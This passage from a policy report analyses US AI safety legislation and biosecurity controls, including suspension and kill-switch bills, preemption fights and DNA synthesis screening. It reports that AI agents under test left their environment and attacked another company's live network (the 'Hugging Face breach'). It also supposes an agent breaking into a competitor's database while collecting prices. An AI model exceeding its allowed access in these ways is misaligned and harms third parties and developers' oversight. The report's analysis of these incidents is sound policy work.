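3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a formal hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The secretary must show the developer the information behind the order and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports it. The secretary may also choose the hearing officer.
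4. While the provisional order is still running, the secretary can replace it with a final order lasting 90 days. This takes a written finding with facts and reasons. Each 90-day renewal takes a new finding based on the facts at that time.
5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

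Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing. If it waits until then, the secretary has until 10 April to decide, which leaves only five days to issue a final order before the provisional order lapses on 15 April. If the developer requests a hearing on the first day, it gets a decision by the end of March, and the provisional order lapses a week later unless a final order follows.

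Under the bill, no court could examine the evidence for a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse, it seems that no court ever could, although a developer could still argue that the law itself was unconstitutional. A secretary could therefore take a model off the market for six weeks on thin evidence without having to defend the decision in court. As safeguards, the bill bars a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different and requires the secretary to send Congress a copy of each order within three days.

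The government has good reason to act before hearing objections, since an AI agent can attack thousands of computers in a day. But Congress should let courts review a provisional order after it lapses, which would not delay an emergency response. At the other extreme, Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge's approval before any suspension.

Even when a court did review a final order, it would consider only whether the secretary had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, not whether the model was dangerous. That makes the secretary's technical evidence important. But the bill requires the secretary to prepare a technical assessment before the written finding only if the department "has published methods bearing on the finding". This gives the department an incentive not to publish methods, because it would then have less to prove.

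An order would also cover altered versions of the model and, unless the order exempted them, later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. The rule on later models is one of the few places where American drafters have dealt with distillation. But an order could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and the Hugging Face breach

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced with Moran, would require companies to build in advance the means to stop a system running, revoke users' access to it, cut off particular accounts and shut it down. Lieu's office says the government's response would be graduated, from slowing a system down to a full shutdown.

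The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order such steps only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, whereas orders under the FRONTIER Act require only a risk. A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If DHS didn't answer within five days, that would count as a refusal, and the company could go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

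The sponsors introduced the bill just after the Hugging Face breach became public, but Broadband Breakfast points to two reasons it might not cover that breach. The bill covers incidents only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and it applies to companies that offer their systems to others. The breach began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

The shutdown duty in the House bill may still apply to unreleased models, though the wording supports either reading. The bill uses sales to identify the company, then applies the duty to "a covered technology of such covered entity". DHS could argue that OpenAI qualifies because it sells other large systems, and that an unreleased model is one of its covered technologies if the computing behind it cost enough. OpenAI would reply that the bill ties both the sales and the revenue to the same system, and an unreleased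 model has earned nothing.

The testing exclusion is harder for DHS to overcome. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", so DHS could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents reached another company's live network. But the phrase "other structured testing" has no such condition, and OpenAI described the incident as occurring during an internal evaluation, so OpenAI would probably win this argument under the current wording.

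A shutdown order would also have come too late to stop the attack, which ended on 13 July, a week before OpenAI learned that its agents were probably responsible. DHS could still have required OpenAI to keep similar agents offline and preserve the records. If the bill had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the incident by 4 August.

The bill's definitions fit the breach poorly because the drafters almost certainly had not heard of it yet. The printed text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The drafters could fix the definitions by excluding only incidents that stay inside the test environment, and by stating that the bill covers a qualifying company's unreleased models.

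The bill's effect on deliberate misuse is less clear. A covered incident includes conduct that "a developer or operator" did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in economic damage. The damage threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws. If a criminal told a company's agent to attack a hospital network and it did, DHS might be able to act, because the developer plainly did not intend the attack. If a person killed people with a toxin made using a chatbot's advice, a court could well decide that the person, not the model's conduct, caused the deaths. The requirement that companies be able to cut off individual accounts is more useful against misuse, because it covers accounts that the company or DHS identifies as posing a risk of lawbreaking.

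### Lawsuits, bans and a law against jailbreaking tools

Two bills would rely on lawsuits by victims rather than enforcement by officials. Crowell & Moring report that the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking incidents. This approach doesn't require a new agency or predictions about which models are dangerous. It would have worked well for the Hugging Face breach, because the victim was a company that could afford lawyers and the source of the attack became known.

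Most victims would have more trouble because they would have to show which model an attacker had used. Hugging Face itself disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Both bills concern hacking, so they would do little about biological misuse. Liability is also a weak deterrent for the worst disasters in any field. A company worth $10 billion can't pay for $100 billion in damage, so once the damage exceeds what the company is worth, a larger disaster costs the owners nothing more.

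Some Democrats and the independent senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress had created an agency to protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation. AISI's tests suggest that some models already have much of that ability, so the ban's reach would depend heavily on how many of the bill's other criteria a model also had to meet.

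Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act is narrower and deals with misuse more directly. It would have NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models, and it would ban software meant to bypass AI safety controls. The ban would give prosecutors a target other than the AI developer, but it would need an exception for researchers, who use the same software to test safeguards.

### The order, the suspension and the accord

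President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before wider release, and the order expressly creates no licensing or permit requirement, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). The review covers only models that do well on the classified cyber benchmark. The order also told agencies to strengthen government networks, offer AI-based defences to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and prioritise prosecuting AI-enabled cybercrime. These measures are probably more dependable than the voluntary review because they need no cooperation from AI companies.

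Later that month the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from the public, which was close to what the order had disclaimed. Lau and colleagues report that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. The firm Legion LegalTech sued over the controls. Commerce rescinded them at the end of the month but said it "reserves the right to reevaluate".

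The legal basis remains in dispute. Commerce's export powers come mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries and to foreign nationals inside the United States. That probably explains how an export rule could close a service to Americans, since a company that can't reliably tell which of its users are foreign has to verify them all or shut everyone out.

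Two objections are serious. First, someone who queries a model over the internet receives answers, not the model, so it is debatable whether anything has been exported. Second, Congress wrote the statute to control what leaves the country or reaches foreign recipients, not to decide whether a product is safe enough to sell at home. The government's best reply to the first is that answers can be sensitive technology when they include a working attack on an unknown software flaw. No court is known to have ruled on the question.

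The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That procedure would have required Commerce to state its grounds, offer Anthropic a hearing and inform Congress. But the rule applies only to actions taken at least in substantial part because of such a risk, so an administration might still use export controls if it said it was acting to keep a model out of foreign hands. If Congress wants to prevent that, it should specify how the emergency procedure and export-control powers interact.

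In September the White House tried persuasion, through the accord that Trump and the heads of six companies signed. Its commitment to internal and external auditors resembles the FRONTIER Act's audits, but no court can enforce it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies whose public claims mislead consumers, so it might still pursue a signatory that claimed to have carried out audits it had not. Opponents of legislation can cite the accord to argue that the companies are already doing what the bills would require. But the companies, having signed it, will find it harder to argue that audits are unworkable.

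### The fight over state laws

Federal law overrides, or preempts, state law where the two conflict or where Congress says so. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that members of Congress have tried to displace state AI laws three times since 2025. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. An attempt to attach preemption to the defence bill for fiscal year 2026 also failed. The third attempt was the draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026.

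Between the second attempt and the third, Trump tried to pressure the states financially. His December 2025 order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia also objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Withholding money may discourage a state from passing a new law, but it leaves existing laws in force. SB 53 took effect about three weeks after the order, and New York and Illinois went on to finish their own laws.

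The June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but left states free to regulate how people use them. Two technology trade associations supported it. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of labour unions, opposed the preemption, and that the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

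When the sponsors turned the draft's safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act in July, they narrowed its preemption of state law but dropped the time limit. The new clause covers only outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could not regulate those subjects until Congress voted to let them. They could still regulate people who use AI and enforce general laws, including those against hacking and murder.

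The clause is also poorly worded. It bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. A summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. But California could argue that its obligations date from January 2026 and so would not be new when a federal act passed. A judge might well agree, in which case the oldest state law would stand but any later improvement to it would be void.

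On 19 November Trahan proposed the opposite approach, a federal floor that would displace weaker state laws but let states keep those that protect the public more. If Congress gave developers seven days to report an incident, that deadline would replace every state deadline under the July bill. Under a floor, it would replace California's 15-day deadline but not the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois.

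Deadlines are easy to rank, but other duties are harder to compare. A state might demand faster reports about fewer kinds of incident, or one annual audit by a stricter auditor in place of two federal audits. Without clear instructions, a court will have to decide, years later, whether such a law is stronger or weaker than the federal one. Trahan's bill text, when it comes, should name an official to decide or let states enforce each stricter provision separately.

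Supporters of a single national standard worry about a patchwork of 50 state laws. Companies that train one model for the whole country can't easily follow conflicting rules about how to train it. So far the rules don't conflict much, since a developer that meets the strictest version of each duty can largely comply with all three state laws. Conflict is a more reasonable worry for the future, especially if states start setting different technical standards for what counts as safe.

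A federal floor seems the better choice until a federal system has proved that it works. Congress could tighten preemption later, whereas a state that had closed its AI safety office would take years to rebuild it. The drawback is political, because preemption is the main thing the bill offers Republicans and companies in return for new duties. Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and Trahan may go ahead without him. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would also set a floor.

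Democrats will still need Republican votes. They will hold 56 seats in the Senate, where ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes, and Democrats will have about 259 House members. A federal floor that passes in 2027 will therefore need either the president's signature or many Republican votes to override a veto.

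### The year-end bills

Obernolte told an audience in September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined AI bill that could go to a floor vote in December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the House Science Committee had by then approved 11 other bills drawn from the June draft, on subjects such as research and cybersecurity, but that none had reached the House floor. Lieu wanted a vote on the AI Kill Switch Act before the session ended. By late November, neither Obernolte nor Lieu had got a vote.

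Members often attach stalled measures to the annual defence bill because Congress passes one every year. The House passed its version for fiscal year 2027 on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. That bill would create a programme to track and fix incidents and security flaws in the Defense Department's own AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate committee's version would modernise how the armed services manage cyber risk and set up a department-wide system for using AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

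These provisions might make military networks harder to attack, but they do not require companies to prevent others from misusing their models, and none of the reported provisions addresses AI-assisted biological weapons. At the start of December, the most prominent AI measure that members wanted to add was tighter limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions, so the restrictions had a better chance of becoming law in 2026 than any of the bills on frontier models.

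## What do lawmakers control outside the AI model?

Lawmakers can regulate the sale of synthetic DNA, restrict risky laboratory research, punish hacking and pay for better network security. These measures also work against an attacker who uses a freely downloadable model or no AI. The strictest new American measure is the November 2026 policy on DNA orders, but it applies only to people who take federal money for life-science research and the companies that want to sell to them.

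### Why act outside the model?

Lawmakers can put checks at the point where someone tries to make a virus from a design, or where malicious code would reach a vulnerable computer. Even if an attacker has removed a model's safeguards, the design and the code harm nobody before then.

In biology, the favoured place for controls outside the AI model is DNA synthesis. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that this has not changed, even though AI now affects nearly every step of weapons development.

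Screening DNA synthesis blocks only one route to a dangerous pathogen. An attacker might instead steal a pathogen or alter an existing one. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science* magazine's reporting, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University as saying there are many ways to modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch. She considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

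### How a supplier screens an order

A laboratory orders DNA by sending a supplier a text file of the sequence, in which each letter stands for one nucleotide, the basic unit of DNA. Before making the DNA, the supplier uses software to compare the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. A match doesn't prove bad intent, because vaccine researchers order parts of dangerous viruses and because harmless organisms share genes with dangerous ones.

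The supplier also checks the customer. Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that when an order raises a concern, the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. If the answers don't resolve the concern, the supplier can refuse the order and report it to the authorities.

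The expensive part of screening gene orders is having staff investigate the ones that software flags. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them malicious, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff would have to investigate about 1,000 harmless orders to find the malicious one. At $200 per investigation, this would add about $2 per order. Gronvall told KPBS (2019) that the price of making genes keeps falling while screening costs stay roughly fixed, so screening takes a growing share of what a supplier earns.

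In 2009 two large manufacturers tried to avoid this expense with a fully automated check against a preselected list. Critics said the check would miss more than the methods many firms already used, and the companies withdrew the plan within months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

### From voluntary guidance to a funding condition

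DNA suppliers began screening orders before any government asked them to. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had a small fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London, and found that many companies screened orders only sometimes or not at all. A U.S. government working group then recommended voluntary guidelines, which were easier to update than a law and needed no regulator to enforce them.

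The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published that guidance in 2010. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal article, calls it the first national screening guidance in the world. HHS asked suppliers to check customers and to compare orders with government lists of controlled pathogens and toxins. It broadened the guidance in 2023, partly because people could rebuild a pathogen from several fragments. Mehta and Hopkins found that by 2024 major suppliers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

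The White House first tied federal research funding to screening in April 2024, when its science office, OSTP, issued the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) in response to President Biden's Executive Order 14110. Funding recipients would have to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that followed the framework. But suppliers attested to their own compliance, and a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told buyers they could comply by finding the supplier's statement on its website.

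According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the screening framework had two stages. From April 2025, suppliers would screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides. From 13 October 2026, the minimum would fall to 50, and suppliers would also look for sequences known to contribute to disease, including those not from a listed pathogen.

President Trump's Executive Order 14292, signed in May 2025, gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came 15 months after that deadline, leaving the rules unclear in the meantime. Epstein and colleagues say the order countermanded the framework's requirements, but Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, still expected the second stage to take effect in October and noted that the promised guidance had not appeared.

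### Whom the November policy leaves free

The U.S. DNA screening policy of 5 November 2026 replaces suppliers' own assurances with outside checks. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that a certified supplier must use a screening service that NIST has verified for orders of 50 or more nucleotides. It must also verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. The screening service reports flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concerns it can't resolve.

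The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Except for limited offline use, new machines must run only jobs that a verified screening service has authorised. A grant recipient that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise purchases.

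The requirements start in phases over 340 days, so the policy will not be fully in force until October 2027. Even then it will leave several groups free:

- **Buyers without federal funding.** Private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can buy from anyone.
- **Suppliers with only private customers.** They need no certification because none of their customers has to ask for it.
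- **Suppliers with both kinds of customer.** NTI notes that they may choose to screen everyone, but nothing requires them to screen private customers.
- **Owners of existing benchtop machines.** The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks but doesn't require them.

An estimated 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding, so a policy tied to that funding does not cover it. The figure probably understates the gap, because an attacker can choose to buy privately. The policy is better suited to stopping someone who misuses a position at a funded university.

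王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also worries that an attacker could split an order into pieces too short for the check and spread them among suppliers. Joining the pieces takes skill. Novices in the 2025 laboratory trial struggled with DNA assembly, but a trained biologist would have less trouble.

Enforcement depends on NIST, which must write standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening services. The policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding", and Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that the funding was uncertain. A later administration could also rewrite the policy without Congress.

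### The letter to Congress and the bills

Two think-tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), organised an open letter asking Congress to make nucleic acid synthesis screening mandatory for everyone. It was published on 3 June 2026, five months before the policy. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates, national security experts and leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

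The letter reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) calls the evidence on current AI-related biological threats "genuinely mixed". It argues that screening is worthwhile regardless of one's views on AI, because scientists recognised the danger decades ago. It also asks for mandatory records of orders and sequences, so that investigators could trace a threat to its source even if each order looked harmless by itself.

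The signatories had different interests. Supporting a duty on DNA suppliers costs an AI executive little. The suppliers would bear the cost, but many already screen and lose orders to rivals that don't. Gammack argues that one careless provider can undermine everyone else's work. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can absorb the cost of a new rule more easily than small ones. They recommend expanding the market for independent screening services so that small suppliers don't have to build their own systems.

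Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the main Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), on 29 January 2026. It would direct the commerce secretary to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NIST would run a "sandbox" for testing biosecurity tools, and the government would review its existing powers for gaps. Fleetwood's newsletter post *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens* puts the maximum fines at $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations.

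S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, a bipartisan House bill, were still pending in mid-November and will lapse if this Congress ends without passing them. NTI wants sponsors to combine the bills early in the next Congress and cover every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, whoever the buyer is. Some state legislators have already proposed their own rules. A California bill, AB 1864, would require screening within the state, though Gammack points out that a customer could order from somewhere else.

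### Britain and the European Union

The United Kingdom published screening guidance in October 2024, but it is voluntary and, unlike the American policy, does not make funding conditional on compliance. The European Commission proposed a much stronger rule in December 2025. Its Biotech Act would apply to every business that sells or makes synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU, and member states would audit suppliers according to risk. Mehta and Hopkins expect the act to be adopted in 2027.

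| Measure | Whom it binds | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national policy | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that sell to them | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility | Issued November 2026, fully in force October 2027 |
| S. 3741 | Suppliers | $500,000 for individuals, $750,000 for organisations | Pending in November 2026 |
| EU Biotech Act | Businesses that sell or make synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | 5% of annual worldwide revenue | Proposal |
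| UK guidance | Nobody | None | Published October 2024 |

For a supplier with $200 million in revenue, the largest EU penalty would be $10 million, about 13 times the Senate bill's maximum for an organisation.

A law in one large market can also influence suppliers elsewhere. American customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins think domestic requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to them. That estimate applies better to a law covering the whole American market than to a policy limited to grant recipients. China has no national screening policy, although some of its largest suppliers follow the industry's voluntary standards.

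### AI designs that screening missed

Screening software traditionally looks for resemblance to known threats. AI makes this less reliable because a design tool can change much of a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its function. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports on a study published in *Science* in October 2025, in which some AI-redesigned protein sequences could evade screening software. The researchers tested this on computers and did not show that the designs would be dangerous.

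Screening companies wrote and distributed fixes before the paper appeared. That is encouraging, but it worked because the people who found the flaw wanted it repaired, and an attacker would keep it secret. A law that listed today's dangerous sequences would therefore quickly become outdated. NTI wants Congress to authorise NIST to test screening services against AI-designed sequences, which seems better than writing a screening method into law.

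### Why the research policy mostly leaves software alone

In July 2026 the White House also issued a policy on high-risk life-science research, under the same executive order as the screening policy. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that some research is too risky to pursue, such as dangerous gain-of-function work and international research without proper oversight. He added that everyone in biomedical research must monitor risks, and that researchers, institutions and funders would be accountable for reporting them, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

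The policy applies to AI-assisted work when a researcher plans to create or modify an actual biological agent. For example, it applies if a laboratory plans to make a virus with a change, proposed by a model, that would make the virus more dangerous. According to the Congressional Research Service, it generally doesn't apply if the researcher only runs the model or develops better design software. The main exception is computational work involving an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern.

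There is good reason to draw the line at making a design, since many designs never work and the same software helps people develop drugs. But a researcher could still publish a dangerous design that somebody else then tries to make. Screening might catch that person, but only if the supplier checks the order and its software recognises the sequence. A narrow duty to review tools trained on data about dangerous human pathogens before they are published would address this gap without burdening most computational biologists.

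### Computer crime committed through an agent

Existing law covers a person who tells an AI agent to break into a computer. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and intentionally using code to cause damage. These offences depend on what the person did and intended, so it shouldn't matter whether the person typed each command or gave an agent a single instruction. Federal law also treats anyone who wilfully causes a criminal act as having committed it. A security tester with the owner's permission commits no crime, because the access is authorised.

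Intent is harder to prove when the agent chooses the method. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to find a competitor's prices, and the agent breaks into the competitor's database. If the owner didn't know this might happen, a prosecutor would probably fail to prove an intentional break-in. The case would be much stronger if the owner saw the agent doing it and told it to continue. A prosecutor would face the same difficulty with a developer whose agents attack a real system during a test, as OpenAI's did, unless there were evidence that someone at the company meant them to.

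President Trump's June 2026 order did not change these rules, but it told the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally, or who use agents to get data unlawfully for a criminal purpose (Rubin, Gass et al., 2026). More prosecutions might deter domestic criminals, but they will do less against attackers in countries that refuse to extradite suspects.

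### Standards and money for cyber defence

Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act in the House on 22 October. The bill would bring AI companies together with operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. According to MeriTalk, NIST would have 180 days to set up a roundtable, which would write voluntary standards for using AI in cyber defence. NIST would also work with companies on ways to stop outsiders from copying a model's abilities through distillation.

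The bill's timetable is slow. If it became law on 1 March 2027, NIST could set up the roundtable as late as 28 August and publish its defensive standards a year after that. By then, freely downloadable models may match GPT-6 Astra's hacking capabilities. The bill sets no deadline for developing the standards on distillation, and no company would have to follow any of the standards. They might still help a small water utility that wants to use AI but has nobody to tell it how.

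More funding could help sooner. Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in fiscal year 2027, $77 million (about 3%) more than in 2026, MeriTalk reports. The proposal includes more than $60 million to fill critical positions and calls for a dedicated adviser in every state and territory.

It would also make at least $5 million available for AI-enabled security testing and related work to protect civilian agencies. That would pay for almost 30,000 runs at $168 each, the cost of a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest test. Finding weaknesses is therefore unlikely to be the main constraint. Agencies need people who can repair them, so the hiring money matters more than you would guess from its modest share of the budget.

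Two other pairs of bills, introduced in September, would protect the biotechnology industry from hackers. One pair would give the Department of Homeland Security 45 days to develop and carry out a plan for treating biotechnology as critical infrastructure, and the other would put CISA in charge of securing genetic data systems, according to Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

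### How these controls compare with rules for developers

Screening DNA orders can work whichever AI model the buyer used, even if that model's safeguards failed, but it covers only one route to a pathogen. Rules for AI developers apply to fewer models but address help with many routes. For example, a chatbot that refuses to troubleshoot a dangerous experiment can hinder someone who already has the organism, which a DNA supplier can't do.

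Screening DNA orders also requires far more companies to cooperate than safeguarding AI models does. A handful of developers make the leading AI models, whereas *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 700 known DNA suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have publicly identifiable screening. By 2030, Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

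Suppose 80% of suppliers screened orders and 90% of those caught a particular dangerous order. A random supplier would then catch it 72% of the time. If an attacker tried five random suppliers, there would be an 81% chance that at least one missed the order, but also a 99.8% chance that at least one caught it. Refusing orders would therefore do little to stop a persistent attacker unless suppliers also reported them quickly. The direct reports to federal authorities could be the most useful part of the November policy, if someone acts on them. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* argues for a legal safe harbour to protect suppliers that share information about suspicious orders with one another.

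For biology, a law requiring all DNA suppliers to screen orders looks like the best next step. It would cause legitimate researchers some expense and delay, but the industry already knows how to screen orders. It should add to AI developers' safeguards, not replace them, because an attacker may not need to order DNA.

Cybersecurity has no comparable checkpoint, and millions of organisations have to secure their own systems. Limits on the most capable models are therefore more valuable there, even if they give defenders only a few months' head start.

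## How did lawmakers respond to earlier biological and computer shocks?

Since 1975 the US Congress has mostly responded to biological and computer shocks by punishing misuse, restricting access to dangerous materials or asking for reports. It passed a related statute within a year and a half of four of the seven shocks described here, and nothing comparable after the other three. None of its statutes set rules for how software companies should secure their products.

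### Recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms, creating recombinant DNA. Some of them feared that an experiment might accidentally create a dangerous microbe, especially since much of the work used *E. coli*, a bacterium that can live in the human gut. No experiment had harmed anyone, so the shock was the scientists' own warning. Scientists at a 1973 conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risk, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a history written for Congress. The academy's panel called for a pause in certain experiments, a committee to write guidelines and an international conference.

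In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at a conference at Asilomar, in California, and recommended safety measures for recombinant DNA research that became stricter as the estimated risk of an experiment rose. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned the recommendations into guidelines and issued them on 23 June 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, the guidelines set four levels of containment, the highest of which required airlocks and protective clothing. Scientists who ignored the guidelines could lose federal funding, but the guidelines did not bind privately funded laboratories.

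On the day NIH issued the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held the first of two hearings on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for this research. At the second, on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The city then appointed a citizens' review board. The city manager told the council in a letter that he had rejected filling it with supporters and opponents of the research (City of Cambridge, 1976). The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony and unanimously found that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

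The council enacted most of the board's recommendations as an ordinance in February 1977, seven months after the moratorium vote. The ordinance required institutions that proposed such research to write a manual of their procedures (Cambridge City Council, 1977). Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, calls it the country's first local ordinance on genetic experimentation.

Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate recombinant DNA research, according to *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* by Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, but none became law. The best known was Senator Edward Kennedy's S. 1217, introduced in April 1977. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a hostile article from the time, objected to its licences, inspections and daily fines. A more modest House bill would have applied the safety requirements of NIH's guidelines to every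 laboratory for two years, as Zimmerman explained in *The Recombinant DNA Act* for the House subcommittee handling it. One Senate bill and one House bill won full committee approval, but neither reached the floor.

The bills failed for several reasons. The House and Senate disagreed over preemption. The House committee's bill would have overridden local rules, while Kennedy wanted to let cities like Cambridge be stricter, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. Much the same dispute now divides the FRONTIER Act's two lead sponsors. Scientists also lobbied hard. In June 1977, 137 people at a scientific conference signed a letter against Kennedy's bill, and by then some of the researchers who had first raised the alarm thought they had overstated the danger. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) adds that two House chairmen disliked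 each other.

It is hard to say which of these mattered most. The National Library of Medicine emphasises divisions within Congress. The chapter "Derailing Legislation" in *Molecular Politics*, Susan Wright's history of the controversy, examines biomedical research as an "affected industry". Fredrickson describes legislators losing interest after the scientists' appeals, but he wanted guidelines rather than a statute, so his account partly defends his own policy. The guidelines probably weakened the case for a law, because most industrial laboratories chose to follow them.

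The research caused no epidemic, and NIH gradually relaxed its rules. By July 1981 it had exempted work with the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of studies. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on NIH's advisory committee, estimated in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode set the research back by two or three years at most. A statute written at the height of the alarm might have written an exaggerated estimate of the risk into law. But guidelines can also be hard to change. Fredrickson concedes that the NIH guidelines needed revision within six months, yet they stayed practically frozen for two and a half years, partly because they contained no procedure for changing them.

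The guidelines dealt with accidents, not deliberate misuse. In June 1982 the advisory committee considered adding a ban on using the technique to develop biological weapons, but decided that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered this.

### Salmonella in Oregon

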